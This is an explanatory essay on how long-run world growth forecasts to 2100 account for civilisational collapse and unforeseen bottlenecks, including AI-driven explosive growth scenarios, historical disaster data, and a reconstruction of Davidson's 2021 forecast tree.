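# Accounting for civilisational collapse and unanticipated bottlenecks in long-run growth forecasts

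## How growth is forecast to 2100 and what the forecasts can leave out

Long-run growth forecasts estimate how much the world economy will produce many decades from now. Climate economists use them to put a price on carbon emissions, governments use them to plan pensions and infrastructure, and researchers who study advanced AI use them to judge how much it might change the century. The forecasts usually measure output as gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts GWP at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Dividing GWP by population gives output per person, a rough measure of living standards. GWP grows faster than output per person by about the population growth rate, so it matters which one a forecast uses.

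Small differences in the annual growth rate lead to very large differences in the size of the economy by 2100. Over 75 years, an economy grows to a little over 2 times its original size at 1% a year, 4.4 times at 2%, 9 times at 3% and 19 times at 4%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, says that output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. He asks whether growth could instead exceed 30% a year before 2100, which he calls explosive growth. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten.

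### Four ways of forecasting

Statistical extrapolation projects the past forward without trying to explain it. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) took income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, filtered out business cycles, and split each country's path into a global trend and the country's own slow-moving distance from that trend. In their simulations, world income per person grows at 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the rate falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. Income would grow threefold at the low end of that range and nineteenfold at the high end. When they reran the model with data only up to 1977, its forecasts were too high: measured against the global trend, about half of the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.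 The data include long national collapses, such as Liberia's, but no collapse of the whole world economy, so the model's probability of a global collapse comes from the assumed shape of its probability curves.

The most common method is a growth model in which the forecaster chooses how fast technology improves. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) lists 22 global projections, 13 of which use this type of model. Output depends on capital, labour and technology. In the simplest version, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra machine adds less output than the one before if the number of workers stays the same, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. In the long run, the chosen rate of technological improvement determines how fast output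 per person grows.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a current example. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, takes population from United Nations projections and assumes that technology improves by 1% a year everywhere and that poorer countries also catch up at various speeds. Under these assumptions, growth in world output slows from about 2.9% a year today to about 1.3% in the second half of the century. Versions from before 2019 assumed that technology improved by 1.5% a year. Over 75 years, the extra half a percentage point makes output per worker about 45% higher, so the forecast depends a good deal on a rate that the model does not explain.

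Expert surveys collect forecasts from people who may be using any of these models, or none. In the survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson examined, the experts' forecasts for growth in output per person averaged 2.1% a year, and every expert gave at least a 90% probability to a rate below 5%. Davidson points out that the organisers showed participants growth figures for the twentieth century only, and never asked about outcomes that participants thought less than 10% likely. A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), covered AI directly. If AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect annual GDP growth of around 4% by 2050, well above official baselines of about 2% but far below 30%. They disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

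The last method fits a curve to thousands of years of data. Roodman assembled estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, starting with perhaps 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each. He fitted an equation in which the growth rate can rise as the economy gets bigger, and added random shocks so that the simulated histories include setbacks like the Black Death. The equation fits the long record well, but the GWP it projects goes to infinity, most likely around 2047. Davidson reports that the same model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043.

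Roodman interprets the predicted infinity as a sign that the equation becomes inaccurate at some point as GWP rises. In a variant where growth uses up natural resources, GWP crashes instead. Actual GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths simulated with the equation from earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the equation implies.

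### Why growth could speed up again

A curve through real data can reach infinity at a definite date if growth speeds up enough as the economy grows. Suppose the growth rate doubles every time the economy doubles. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and so on, and the whole endless series fits into 200 years. The growth rate can rise less steeply than this and the total time will still be finite, as long as each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the economy never reaches infinite size.

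The usual explanation for why a bigger economy would grow faster is that ideas can be shared without being used up. Two factories need twice the machines and workers of one, but both can use the same design. In Roodman's worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation, taking each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a factor of four in the first generation.

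For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop stopped working around 1880 in the richer countries, where families began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population. Growth per person in the leading economies settled at about 2%, and Davidson thinks it most likely stayed even that high because the number of researchers kept growing. If that is right, slower population growth this century should mean slower economic growth too, and Davidson considers stagnation quite plausible.

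AI that could replace workers might restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Higher output doesn't quickly increase the number of people, but it can buy more computers and robots. If these could do what workers and researchers do, more output would provide more labour and therefore more ideas, and growth could accelerate as it did before 1880. Davidson finds that many standard growth models, including ones built to explain steady modern growth, predict explosive growth once machines can substitute well enough for people. This holds even though ideas are getting harder to find, because the research workforce would grow faster and faster.

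How much weight this deserves depends partly on whether the loop explains past growth. As evidence that it does, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer's work on five regions that were long cut off from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE exactly matches their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But five regions is a small sample, and the larger ones may simply have started with better crops and animals. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration but doesn't rule one out. In 2021 Davidson used a forecast tree, a sequence of questions with a probability on each answer, to put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%.

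### What a forecast takes for granted

All of these forecasts hold only under certain conditions, and their authors do not always say which. A conditional forecast holds only if some stated event does or does not happen. An unconditional forecast includes every outcome, each with its probability. Suppose a forecaster expects GWP to grow at 2% a year for 75 years provided civilisation does not collapse, and so to reach 4.4 times its present level. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a collapse that leaves GWP at half its present level at the end of the period. The unconditional average is then

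0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 4.0.

A steady growth rate of about 1.9% would give the same result. In the average alone, a one-in-ten chance of disaster looks like a very small change in the growth rate, even though neither future has growth of 1.9%. The forecaster needs to report both futures as well as the average.

The leading projections are mostly conditional in this sense. Liu and McKibbin write that the baselines they collected are conservative about technological breakthroughs and about social and political change. They think these shocks are likely over such long periods, but too uncertain in nature to justify including. This is a reasonable way to build a baseline for comparing policies, but it is a mistake to read that baseline as an average of possible futures weighted by their probability. Guillemette warns against treating the OECD scenarios as predictions, and notes that their smooth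 curve of climate damage ignores possible tipping points in the climate. In the harsher of the two OECD scenarios without a faster energy transition, climate change cuts world output by 36% in 2100. If we compound the published growth rates and allow for the extra damage, the world economy in that scenario is still more than twice its present size at the end of the century.

Three kinds of event can make a growth forecast wrong, and they call for different treatment. Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the economic, technical and institutional capacities that sustain modern society, whether or not people later rebuild them. A known bottleneck is an input, task or rule that limits output however much everything else grows. Davidson's examples include regulation of AI, the time it takes to run physical experiments, and jobs such as care work, where customers may insist on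 a human. An unanticipated bottleneck is a limit that the forecaster has not identified, so the forecaster can say little about any specific one. Davidson lists "other unanticipated bottlenecks" among the objections to explosive growth.

Collapse destroys existing output, so it threatens a forecast of 1% growth as much as one of 30%. A bottleneck limits future growth. For example, slow physical experiments might rule out growth of 30% a year without affecting a forecast of 2%. Forecasters can include a known bottleneck in their equations and debate its size, but for an unanticipated one they can only assign a probability and guess the effect.

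A forecast can also fail when no disaster has occurred. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. Their formula puts population at about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It matched the estimates to within about 7% on average, and it implied that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the choice of day as a joke. In 2020 he wrote that the prediction looked no more possible than before.

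Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a report from 1960, explained that the projection assumed no large-scale disaster such as nuclear war, a cooperative world society, an unlimited supply of food, and population growth that kept accelerating as it had since the time of Christ. There was no nuclear war, and hunger did not stop the increase. The last assumption, which only restated the extrapolation as a condition, failed. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, as people around the world chose to have smaller families. The equation had no term for that choice. Nobody could have predicted it from the equation's good fit to two thousand years of data, or from a careful estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

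Anyone who builds or relies on a growth forecast for 2100 has to determine which futures it already includes and how much probability to shift from those to the ones it leaves out.

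## Defining collapse and what it does to output

A probability of collapse means little unless the forecaster defines collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, forecasters with a record of accuracy gave a median chance of 9% to a catastrophe by 2100 and 1% to human extinction. Economists who study national disasters use a much lower threshold, a 10% fall in a country's output per person. Such falls have begun in about 3.7% of normal years since 1870, and at that rate an average country has a more than 90% chance of at least one by 2100. Combining the probability under one definition with the damage under another would produce a meaningless estimate.

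### Definitions in use

The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Anyone can check this definition against population figures, but it doesn't measure the change in output, and it may exclude some very large disasters. According to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, puts the global share at about 20%, but notes that the deaths came over a few decades, so even the Black Death may not qualify.

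Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, use output and consumption per person instead. They measure each fall from its peak to the following low point and count it as a disaster if it reaches 10%. Raising the threshold to 15% lowers the annual chance of a GDP disaster from 3.7% to 1.9%. Both thresholds are far too low to define a collapse. The list of disasters includes a 16% fall in American GDP per person up to 1947, which probably came from demobilisation after the Second World War and left consumption almost unchanged.

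A third approach is based on what a society can still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines civilisational collapse in nearly the sense already given, as a large and persistent loss of capacities, and proposes no numerical threshold. Assessors must choose which functions matter, measure the loss, and say how much restoration would be enough, so two forecasters could agree on the facts of a disaster and still disagree about whether it was a collapse.

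Extinction is easier to define than collapse, although sources differ on the threshold. The tournament counted any population below 5,000 as extinct, while Sienicki and Sienicki require that nobody is left. Extinction ends all human production, whether or not machines carry on. It is also much harder to cause than collapse, because people live in many places and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. Published estimates of "existential risk" match neither definition of extinction because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, the term also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

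The choice of definition can change a conclusion. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster scientific progress is worth having if it also brings forward engineered pandemics. If extra deaths are the only harm, the benefits outweigh it as long as the pandemics raise the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. Clancy finds that the tournament's forecasts are well below that. If the possible harms include the end of advanced civilisation, the answer depends on how much the long-run future is worth and which forecasters to believe. Clancy estimates that the subject experts' forecasts imply an annual death risk 20 times as high as the generalists' forecasts do, and an annual extinction risk 140 times as high.

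For a growth forecast, collapse has to be defined as a lasting loss of output. One workable definition is a fall in GWP to less than half its previous peak, starting before 2100 and lasting at least ten years. Other forecasters may prefer other numbers, but they need to specify how deep the fall must be, how long it must last, when it must start and what it is measured from. If the economy was growing at 30% a year, three years without growth would leave output 54% below trend, even though it never fell. Measuring from the previous peak avoids counting such a pause as a collapse.

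### Severity, duration and recoverability

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the size of a collapse from how long it lasts and from whether recovery remains possible. A society might stay poor for centuries and still be able to recover, so its failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will. Two catastrophes that do the same immediate damage can lead to very different economies in 2100 if only one leaves survivors with knowledge and the ability to organise.

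A simulation by Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, sets separate values for how much technology survives a collapse, how long society then lies dormant, and what share of the original resources becomes available again afterwards. It follows ten imagined futures for civilisation over 1,000 years. In each one, technology grows by a fixed amount a year while resources run down, and collapse comes when the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. In a future with an authoritarian government and scarce resources, 60% of technology survives, the dormant period lasts 40 years and 15% of resources return. In another, where people live simply within tight ecological limits, the figures are 20%, 100 years and 10%.

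The two settings that matter most are the share of resources that returns and the speed at which society uses resources up. Blanco and colleagues chose the values to fit the story behind each future, and they state that the values do not come from observation. A growth forecaster can borrow the model's structure but will need another source for the values.

### Total output and output per person

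A disaster that kills people lowers total output, but it can raise output per person. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse for the Forethought Foundation, mentions an argument that the Black Death left European survivors with as much as double the resources they had before. After the plague, fewer people shared the same land.

If a third of the workforce dies, land and capital are undamaged, and α is one third (a common choice), the growth equation Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α) implies that total output falls by 24%. Because there are also a third fewer people to share that output, output per person rises by 14%. This assumes that the survivors can work all the remaining land and capital, which is reasonable for fields and ploughs but not for an economy that depends on specialists such as power-grid engineers. If the loss of specialists also lowers A, output per person can easily fall.

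Barro and Ursúa's data are all per person, so a plague like the Black Death might not appear in them as a disaster, even as the total economy shrank by a quarter. Anyone who applies their figures to GWP has to add the effect of the deaths.

A GWP forecast can also understate how much worse off people become, especially in wartime, because consumption can fall further than output. Consumption per person in Britain fell by 17% in each of the two world wars, while GDP rose because the country was producing weapons. In 31 wartime disasters where Barro and Ursúa could match the two measures, consumption fell by 32% on average and GDP by 27%.

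### How deep the falls have been and how much came back

Barro and Ursúa found 152 GDP disasters in 36 countries and 95 consumption disasters in 24. On average, GDP per person fell by 21% and consumption by 22%, and the decline from peak to low point lasted about three and a half years. GDP per person fell by at least 40% in only 14 of the GDP disasters. The deepest falls occurred during the Second World War, when GDP per person fell by 74% in Germany, by 66% in Greece and Taiwan, and by about half in Japan and the Netherlands.

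The full record is probably worse, because countries tend to stop collecting statistics during their worst crises. Malaysia and Singapore have figures from 1900 onwards but none for most of the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa left both countries out, since including them with the gap would have made disasters look rarer than they were. Earlier compilations sometimes filled such gaps with guesses. One showed Mexico's economy following a smooth trend through the revolution and civil war of the 1910s.

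The depth of a fall doesn't show how much of it lasts. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) estimates the lasting part for the same 24 countries, using a statistical model in which part of each shock fades and part remains. It estimates that an average disaster lasts about six years and lowers consumption by about 30% relative to the path it would have followed without the disaster. Roughly half of that loss is later recovered, leaving a lasting loss of 14% or 15%.

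Lasting losses vary widely around the average. The Second World War caused a lasting loss of only about 7% in French consumption, which is typical of European countries. In South Korea, the model treats the years from 1940 to 1960, including the Korean War, as one long disaster with a lasting loss of 48%. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that there is a real chance that consumption will still be less than half of what it would otherwise have been 20 or 25 years after a disaster begins. They also cite research on 190 countries since 1960, which found that output partly recovered after civil wars but not after financial crises or political shocks. Other work they cite found that cities largely recovered from large shocks.

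The growth equation offers one explanation for why countries recover well from bombing. Destroying half of a country's capital cuts output by 21% if α is one third. Because machines are scarce, each new one adds more than usual, and the economy gradually returns towards its old path. If the country instead loses half of A, the level of technology, which in practice includes the skills and institutions that make technology useful, output falls by half straight away. It then keeps falling, because people have less to invest and the capital stock shrinks, until output per worker is 65% below its old path. By this reasoning, a collapse that destroys capacities should be much harder to recover from than one that destroys buildings, even if output falls equally far at first.

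National disasters are weak evidence about a global one, partly because they are not independent of each other. In a slightly larger set of 39 countries, nearly half of the GDP disasters (74 of 169) belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression. Even those events spared much of the world. American GDP, for example, grew strongly during the Second World War. In Nakamura and colleagues' model, a country has a 62% chance of being drawn into a world disaster when one begins.

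Countries that escape a disaster can sell food and machines to the ones that didn't, lend them money and teach them what they have forgotten. After a truly global collapse there may be nobody to do this, so the recoveries of the 1950s are probably too hopeful a guide. The data are also biased towards good outcomes, because Barro and Ursúa could only use countries with nearly complete records going back to before 1914, and a society that had permanently lost its institutions would not have such records.

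Barro and Ursúa found that the sizes of the disasters roughly follow a power law, in which falls become rarer at a regular rate as they get larger. The largest fall in the data is 74%, in one country. Nobody knows whether a worldwide fall of 80% or 90% would follow the same curve, so extending the curve to falls of that size may give the wrong probability.

### Whether industrial civilisation would recover

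There are no modern data on deeper collapses, so the debate relies on history and on what survivors would have to work with. Rodriguez considers a very bad case in which survivors lose both industry and farming and go back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return fairly easily, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age ended and the climate became stable.

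Industry would be harder to recover than farming. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* summarises the philosopher Karim Jebari's argument that many societies developed farming independently, but only one industrialised. China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise. Jebari concludes that industrialisation may have been a "lucky shot", and that we have little reason to expect it a second time.

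Rodriguez replies that we should expect to see only one independent case of industrialisation, whether such events are common or rare. By the eighteenth century, ideas and goods moved around the world so quickly that other countries would copy the first to industrialise long before they could do it independently. Some historians also think that the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. Still, we can infer very little from one event about how often such events occur. Rodriguez guesses that if we could rerun history many times, industry would usually appear between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. On a more pessimistic assumption, the average wait is 90,000 years.

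Survivors would still have books, engines to take apart, seed banks and large amounts of scrap metal. Rodriguez thinks this would make recovery between 3 and 90 times faster than the original rise of technological society. Her best guess is that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. She puts the odds of an eventual recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, but these odds account only for the risk that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, would wipe people out before then. They assume that industry comes back if people survive long enough.

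One reason to doubt this is that earlier generations dug up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. In an essay excerpted by Gizmodo, Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research, considers whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels and answers "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said that lasting stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her. Her main worry was extreme climate change, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and last for hundreds of thousands of years.

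Jebari's argument seems too strong, since it gives almost no weight to the knowledge and materials that survivors would inherit. Rodriguez's 97% seems too high for the reason given above. But their disagreement hardly matters for a forecast that ends in 2100. Even Rodriguez's fastest recovery from a hunter-gatherer existence takes a century, so GWP would still be close to zero in 2100 after a collapse that deep. The speed of recovery matters much more after a shallower collapse that leaves some industry running.

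### Three ways to write collapse into an output path

After defining collapse, the forecaster has to specify how it changes output over time. In a temporary drop, output falls and then returns to its old trend. In a permanent drop in level, output falls and then grows at the old rate from that lower level, so it never catches up with the old trend. In a lasting change in growth, output grows more slowly from the collapse onwards and falls further and further behind the old trend.

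A world economy growing at 2% a year from 2026 would reach 4.3 times its present size by 2100. Suppose instead a collapse halves output in 2050.

- If the drop is temporary and output is back on trend by 2070, the economy in 2100 is 4.3 times its present size, as if nothing had happened. To catch up, it has to grow at 5.6% a year for twenty years.
- If the drop in level is permanent, the economy reaches about 2.2 times its present size.
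- If output halves and then stops growing altogether, the economy in 2100 is about 0.8 times its present size.

A forecast that reports only the level of output in 2100 would miss the temporary collapse. Over the twenty years of recovery, people would lose between five and six years' worth of normal output, and many would no doubt die. If the forecast is about living standards or human welfare, the whole path of output matters.

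The historical evidence suggests that output recovers about half of its fall after a disaster and that the rest of the loss is permanent. There is weaker evidence for a lasting effect on the growth rate. Nakamura and colleagues found no systematic tendency for growth to be faster or slower after disasters. Many countries had thirty years of fast growth after the Second World War, but not after the First World War or the Great Depression.

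Theory gives more reason to worry about slower growth after a global collapse. If growth depends on the number of people looking for new ideas, as Davidson thinks it does, a disaster that kills a large share of the world's researchers will slow progress everywhere. A country that suffers alone can still use ideas from abroad, which may be why the national data show no such effect. The link between collapse and slower growth is even stronger in models where a larger economy grows faster. If the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, halving the economy also halves the growth rate. Someone who forecasts explosive growth with such a model can't consistently treat collapse as a one-off drop in output that leaves the growth rate unchanged.

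A permanent drop in level is the easiest of the three to convert into a growth rate. Let d be the share of trend output that is still missing at the end of the forecast, and T the number of years it covers. Average growth is then lower by

−ln(1 − d) / T.

For 2026 to 2100, T is 74. If the economy ends at half its trend level, d is 0.5 and average growth is lower by 0.693/74, or about 0.94 percentage points a year. If it ends 90% below trend, the reduction is 2.303/74, or about 3.1 points. The formula is exact when growth compounds continuously, and very close when it compounds annually at ordinary rates.

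| Output missing in 2100, relative to trend | Reduction in average growth, points a year | World economy in 2100 as a multiple of today's, if trend growth is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 6.2 | 0.04 |

If a collapse leaves output 75% below trend in 2100, the economy that year will be about the size of today's, which is one reason to state whether a loss is relative to trend or to the present. The first column shows the loss remaining in 2100, which may be much smaller than the loss at the worst point. If output fell by half and the historical pattern held, about half of the loss would be recovered. Output would then end 25% below trend, and average growth would fall by 0.39 percentage points instead of 0.94.

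A permanent drop in output relative to trend lowers average growth to 2100 by the same amount whenever it happens. If output falls to half its trend level and stays there, a collapse in 2030 has the same effect on average growth as one in 2095, although it means 65 more years of reduced output. A lasting fall in the growth rate has a larger effect the earlier it starts. If growth falls from 2% to 1% in 2050, output in 2100 is 39% below trend, compared with 9% if growth falls in 2090.

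One can also think of a permanent drop in output as a delay. An economy that loses half its output needs 35 years to recover if it then grows at 2% a year, but less than three at 30%. After a 90% loss, recovery takes 116 years at 2% and about nine at 30%. The same collapse therefore changes a forecast of ordinary growth far more than one of explosive growth, provided that whatever was driving the explosive growth survives.

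The formula cannot represent extinction, which leaves no human output, because the reduction in growth becomes infinite as d approaches 1. A forecaster has to list extinction as a separate outcome with its own probability.

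## Finding out whether an existing forecast includes collapse

Anyone adding the risk of collapse to an existing growth forecast first needs to know how much of that risk the forecast already includes. Otherwise they may count it twice. Five checks usually show how much is included.

1. Read the exact question that the experts answered, or the definition of what the model projects. Look for stated conditions and for instructions to leave something out, and work out how the definition would classify a world that collapses and then recovers.
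2. List the possible outcomes and add up their probabilities. If they come to 100% and none of them is a collapse, the forecast either gives collapse no probability or hides it in a broader category. To find out which, ask whether any of the numbers would have to change if the risk of nuclear war doubled.
3. Calculate the chance that the world ends up poorer than it started, or only half as rich. Then find out whether that chance comes from somebody's judgement, from data, or merely from the shape of a fitted curve.
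4. Check which years and countries the data cover. A model fitted to a growing world economy contains no evidence on how often world economies collapse.
5. Ask the author.

The checks sometimes disagree. The wording of a question may allow for collapse even though nobody who answered it was considering one. In that case, the origin of the numbers is the better guide, because adding a probability of collapse won't double count if the respondents didn't include one.

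### The 2021 forecast tree

Davidson's tree ends in four outcomes, which he defined by the annual growth of world output per person.

- Explosive growth: growth stays above 30% for more than ten years, starting before 2100. He put this at about 30%.
- A significant increase: there is no explosive growth, but growth stays above 5% for more than twenty years, starting before 2100. He put this at about 8%.
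- Exponential growth: neither of these happens, and average growth stays within its recent range, between 1.5% and 5%. He put this at about 25%.
- Sub-exponential growth: neither acceleration happens, and average growth is below 1.5%. He put this at about 40%.

These figures add up to 103% because Davidson rounded them to avoid false precision. With rounding errors that large, a reader can't tell from the published figures whether he set aside a few per cent for something else, and has to rebuild the tree from its parts to find out.

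It starts with the question of whether anyone will develop a virtual worker, meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely, by 2080. Davidson chose 2080 because some growth models need a few decades to reach 30% growth even after machines can replace people, although he suspected that a few years would be enough. In 2021 he put the probability of a virtual worker by 2080 at 45%, based on a weighted average of three sources. A framework by his colleague Ajeya Cotra for estimating when the necessary computing power would become affordable, from which he took 50%, received a weight of 0.7. A survey of AI experts (45%) and his own earlier report on what to expect before considering detailed evidence (15%) each received 0.15. The weighted average is 44%. These figures reflect opinion in 2021, so a new forecast would need new inputs.

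Davidson next estimated how likely it is that AI that can replace workers tends to produce explosive growth, assuming the virtual worker arrives. He started from the 80% weight he placed on theories in which research is the source of growth. He raised this to 90% because several other theories lead to the same result, then lowered it back to 80% in case none of the theories can be trusted once machines can replace all human labour. He then allowed a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck prevents explosive growth, a figure based on very little research. If there is such a bottleneck, he thought it 80% likely to take hold only after growth has passed 5%, partly because large countries such as China had already grown faster than that.

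On the other branches, Davidson put the chance of a growth slowdown at 65%. He started with the 75% weight he gave to the theory that steady growth requires ever more researchers, which slower population growth would make harder to achieve. He then subtracted ten percentage points because AI that falls short of replacing workers might still speed up growth. Where no virtual worker arrives, he also allowed a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause, such as software that emulates human brains.

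| Path through the tree | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker, tendency to explosive growth, no bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
| The same, but a bottleneck takes hold above 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 | 7.2% | Significant increase |
| The same, but a bottleneck takes hold below 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.20 | 1.8% | Exponential |
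| Virtual worker, no such tendency, growth slows | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.65 | 5.9% | Sub-exponential |
| Virtual worker, no such tendency, growth does not slow | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.35 | 3.2% | Exponential |
| No virtual worker, explosive growth anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No virtual worker, growth slows | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Sub-exponential |
| No virtual worker, growth does not slow | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Exponential |

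Without intermediate rounding, the paths add up to 28.1% for explosive growth, 7.2% for a significant increase, 23.8% for exponential growth and 40.9% for sub-exponential growth. The total is exactly 100%, which leaves no probability for collapse.

Two details of the reconstruction are open to question, but neither affects the total. The reconstruction counts the 1.8% in the third row as exponential growth, which assumes that a bottleneck below 5% still leaves growth in its usual range. If a virtual worker arrives but there is no tendency to explosive growth, Davidson's main text gives a 65% chance of a slowdown, while a footnote gives 50% because very advanced AI might at least keep growth from falling. With the footnote's figure, exponential growth comes to 25.2% and sub-exponential growth to 39.5%. Davidson also warned that on a different day he might have put explosive growth anywhere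 between 15% and 60%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The probabilities in a tree of yes-or-no questions always add up to 100%, even if its author overlooked a possibility, so the total can't show whether the forecast includes collapse. One way to check is to take a world that collapses and see which of the four outcomes' definitions it meets. A world that has ten years of growth above 30% and then collapses in 2090 counts as explosive growth. A world that collapses in 2050 without a boom first, and is still poor in 2100, has average growth below 1.5% and so counts as sub-exponential. The definitions therefore have room for collapse, mostly in the largest category.

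The probabilities in Davidson's tree do not account for collapse. The 41% for sub-exponential growth comes almost entirely from the theory about researchers and population. Davidson noted that growth could also slow for other reasons, such as limited resources, but he assumed that these cancelled out against reasons for faster growth and made no adjustment. If the risk of nuclear war doubled, no number in the tree would change. A collapse in 2050 would presumably end AI research, but none of the reasons he gave for the 45% at the top of the tree mentions that possibility. When a reader asked him, Davidson confirmed that all four probabilities are conditional on no collapse from any cause, though they allow for AI reshaping society in a way that stops growth.

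### What the low tail of a survey can reveal

A survey forecast may have a low tail, even though it has no branches to add up. Davidson examined a survey of growth to 2100 from *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018). The paper combines the experts' answers into a normal distribution for average annual growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100, with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. If average growth is below zero, the world is poorer per person in 2100 than in 2010. Zero is 2.06/1.12 = 1.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the distribution gives this outcome a probability of about 3%.

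None of the experts gave this 3% figure, so it isn't their allowance for collapse. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2015), a set of slides from when the survey had eleven responses, reproduces the question. The organisers asked for the growth rates at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, without mentioning any condition or any kind of disaster. In the final results, the combined answer for the 10th percentile was about 0.6% a year, which would still make the world 70% richer per person in 2100 than in 2010. The part of the distribution below that rate, including the whole of the 3%, comes from the decision to draw a normal curve through the answers.

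The experts' answers could reveal a large allowance for collapse but not a small one. An expert whose forecast without collapse matched the fitted curve exactly would have a 10th percentile of 0.6%. If this expert also gave collapse a 9% chance, collapse would take up nearly all of the lowest tenth of the forecast, and the 10th percentile would fall to about −0.5%. The combined answer is far higher than that. If the expert gave collapse a 3% chance, the 10th percentile would fall only to about 0.4%. Nobody could detect a drop of that size, because according to Davidson the combined percentiles can change by up to 0.2 points depending on whether one averages the experts' forecasts or takes their median.

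The curve also implies that deep collapses are very unlikely. It gives a 0.6% chance that the world will be less than half as rich per person in 2100 as in 2010, and about a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will be less than a tenth as rich. The experts didn't provide that second figure, and few people who have thought about nuclear war or engineered pandemics would accept it.

Combining the experts into one curve hides their disagreement too. Among the first eleven, one expert's fitted curve has a mean of 0.60% and a standard deviation of 2.16, which implies a 39% chance that the world is poorer per person in 2100. Another's has a mean of 2.34% and a standard deviation of 0.17, which implies practically no chance. The eleven probabilities average nearly 7%. But Christensen averaged the experts' percentiles before fitting the group's curve, and that curve gives only 2.3%, about a third of that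 average.

Even an accurate estimate of the tail would not give the probability of collapse. Output per person could shrink by 0.1% a year for 90 years without a collapse. A collapse could also leave average growth well outside the tail. If growth were on course for the mean of 2.06% a year and a collapse permanently cut output per person to half its trend level, average growth from 2010 to 2100 would still be about 1.3%. A tail test can therefore find only collapses from which the world has not grown back by the final year.

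Davidson sees an advantage in the survey because experts can account for breaks in the trend, which is hard to do in formal models. But there is little sign that the experts did so, and the figures they received covered a century without a global collapse. It is therefore sensible to treat the survey as a forecast of growth without collapse, and then to check whether the final result would change much if the survey already included about 3% for collapse.

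### Statistical and climate-policy projections

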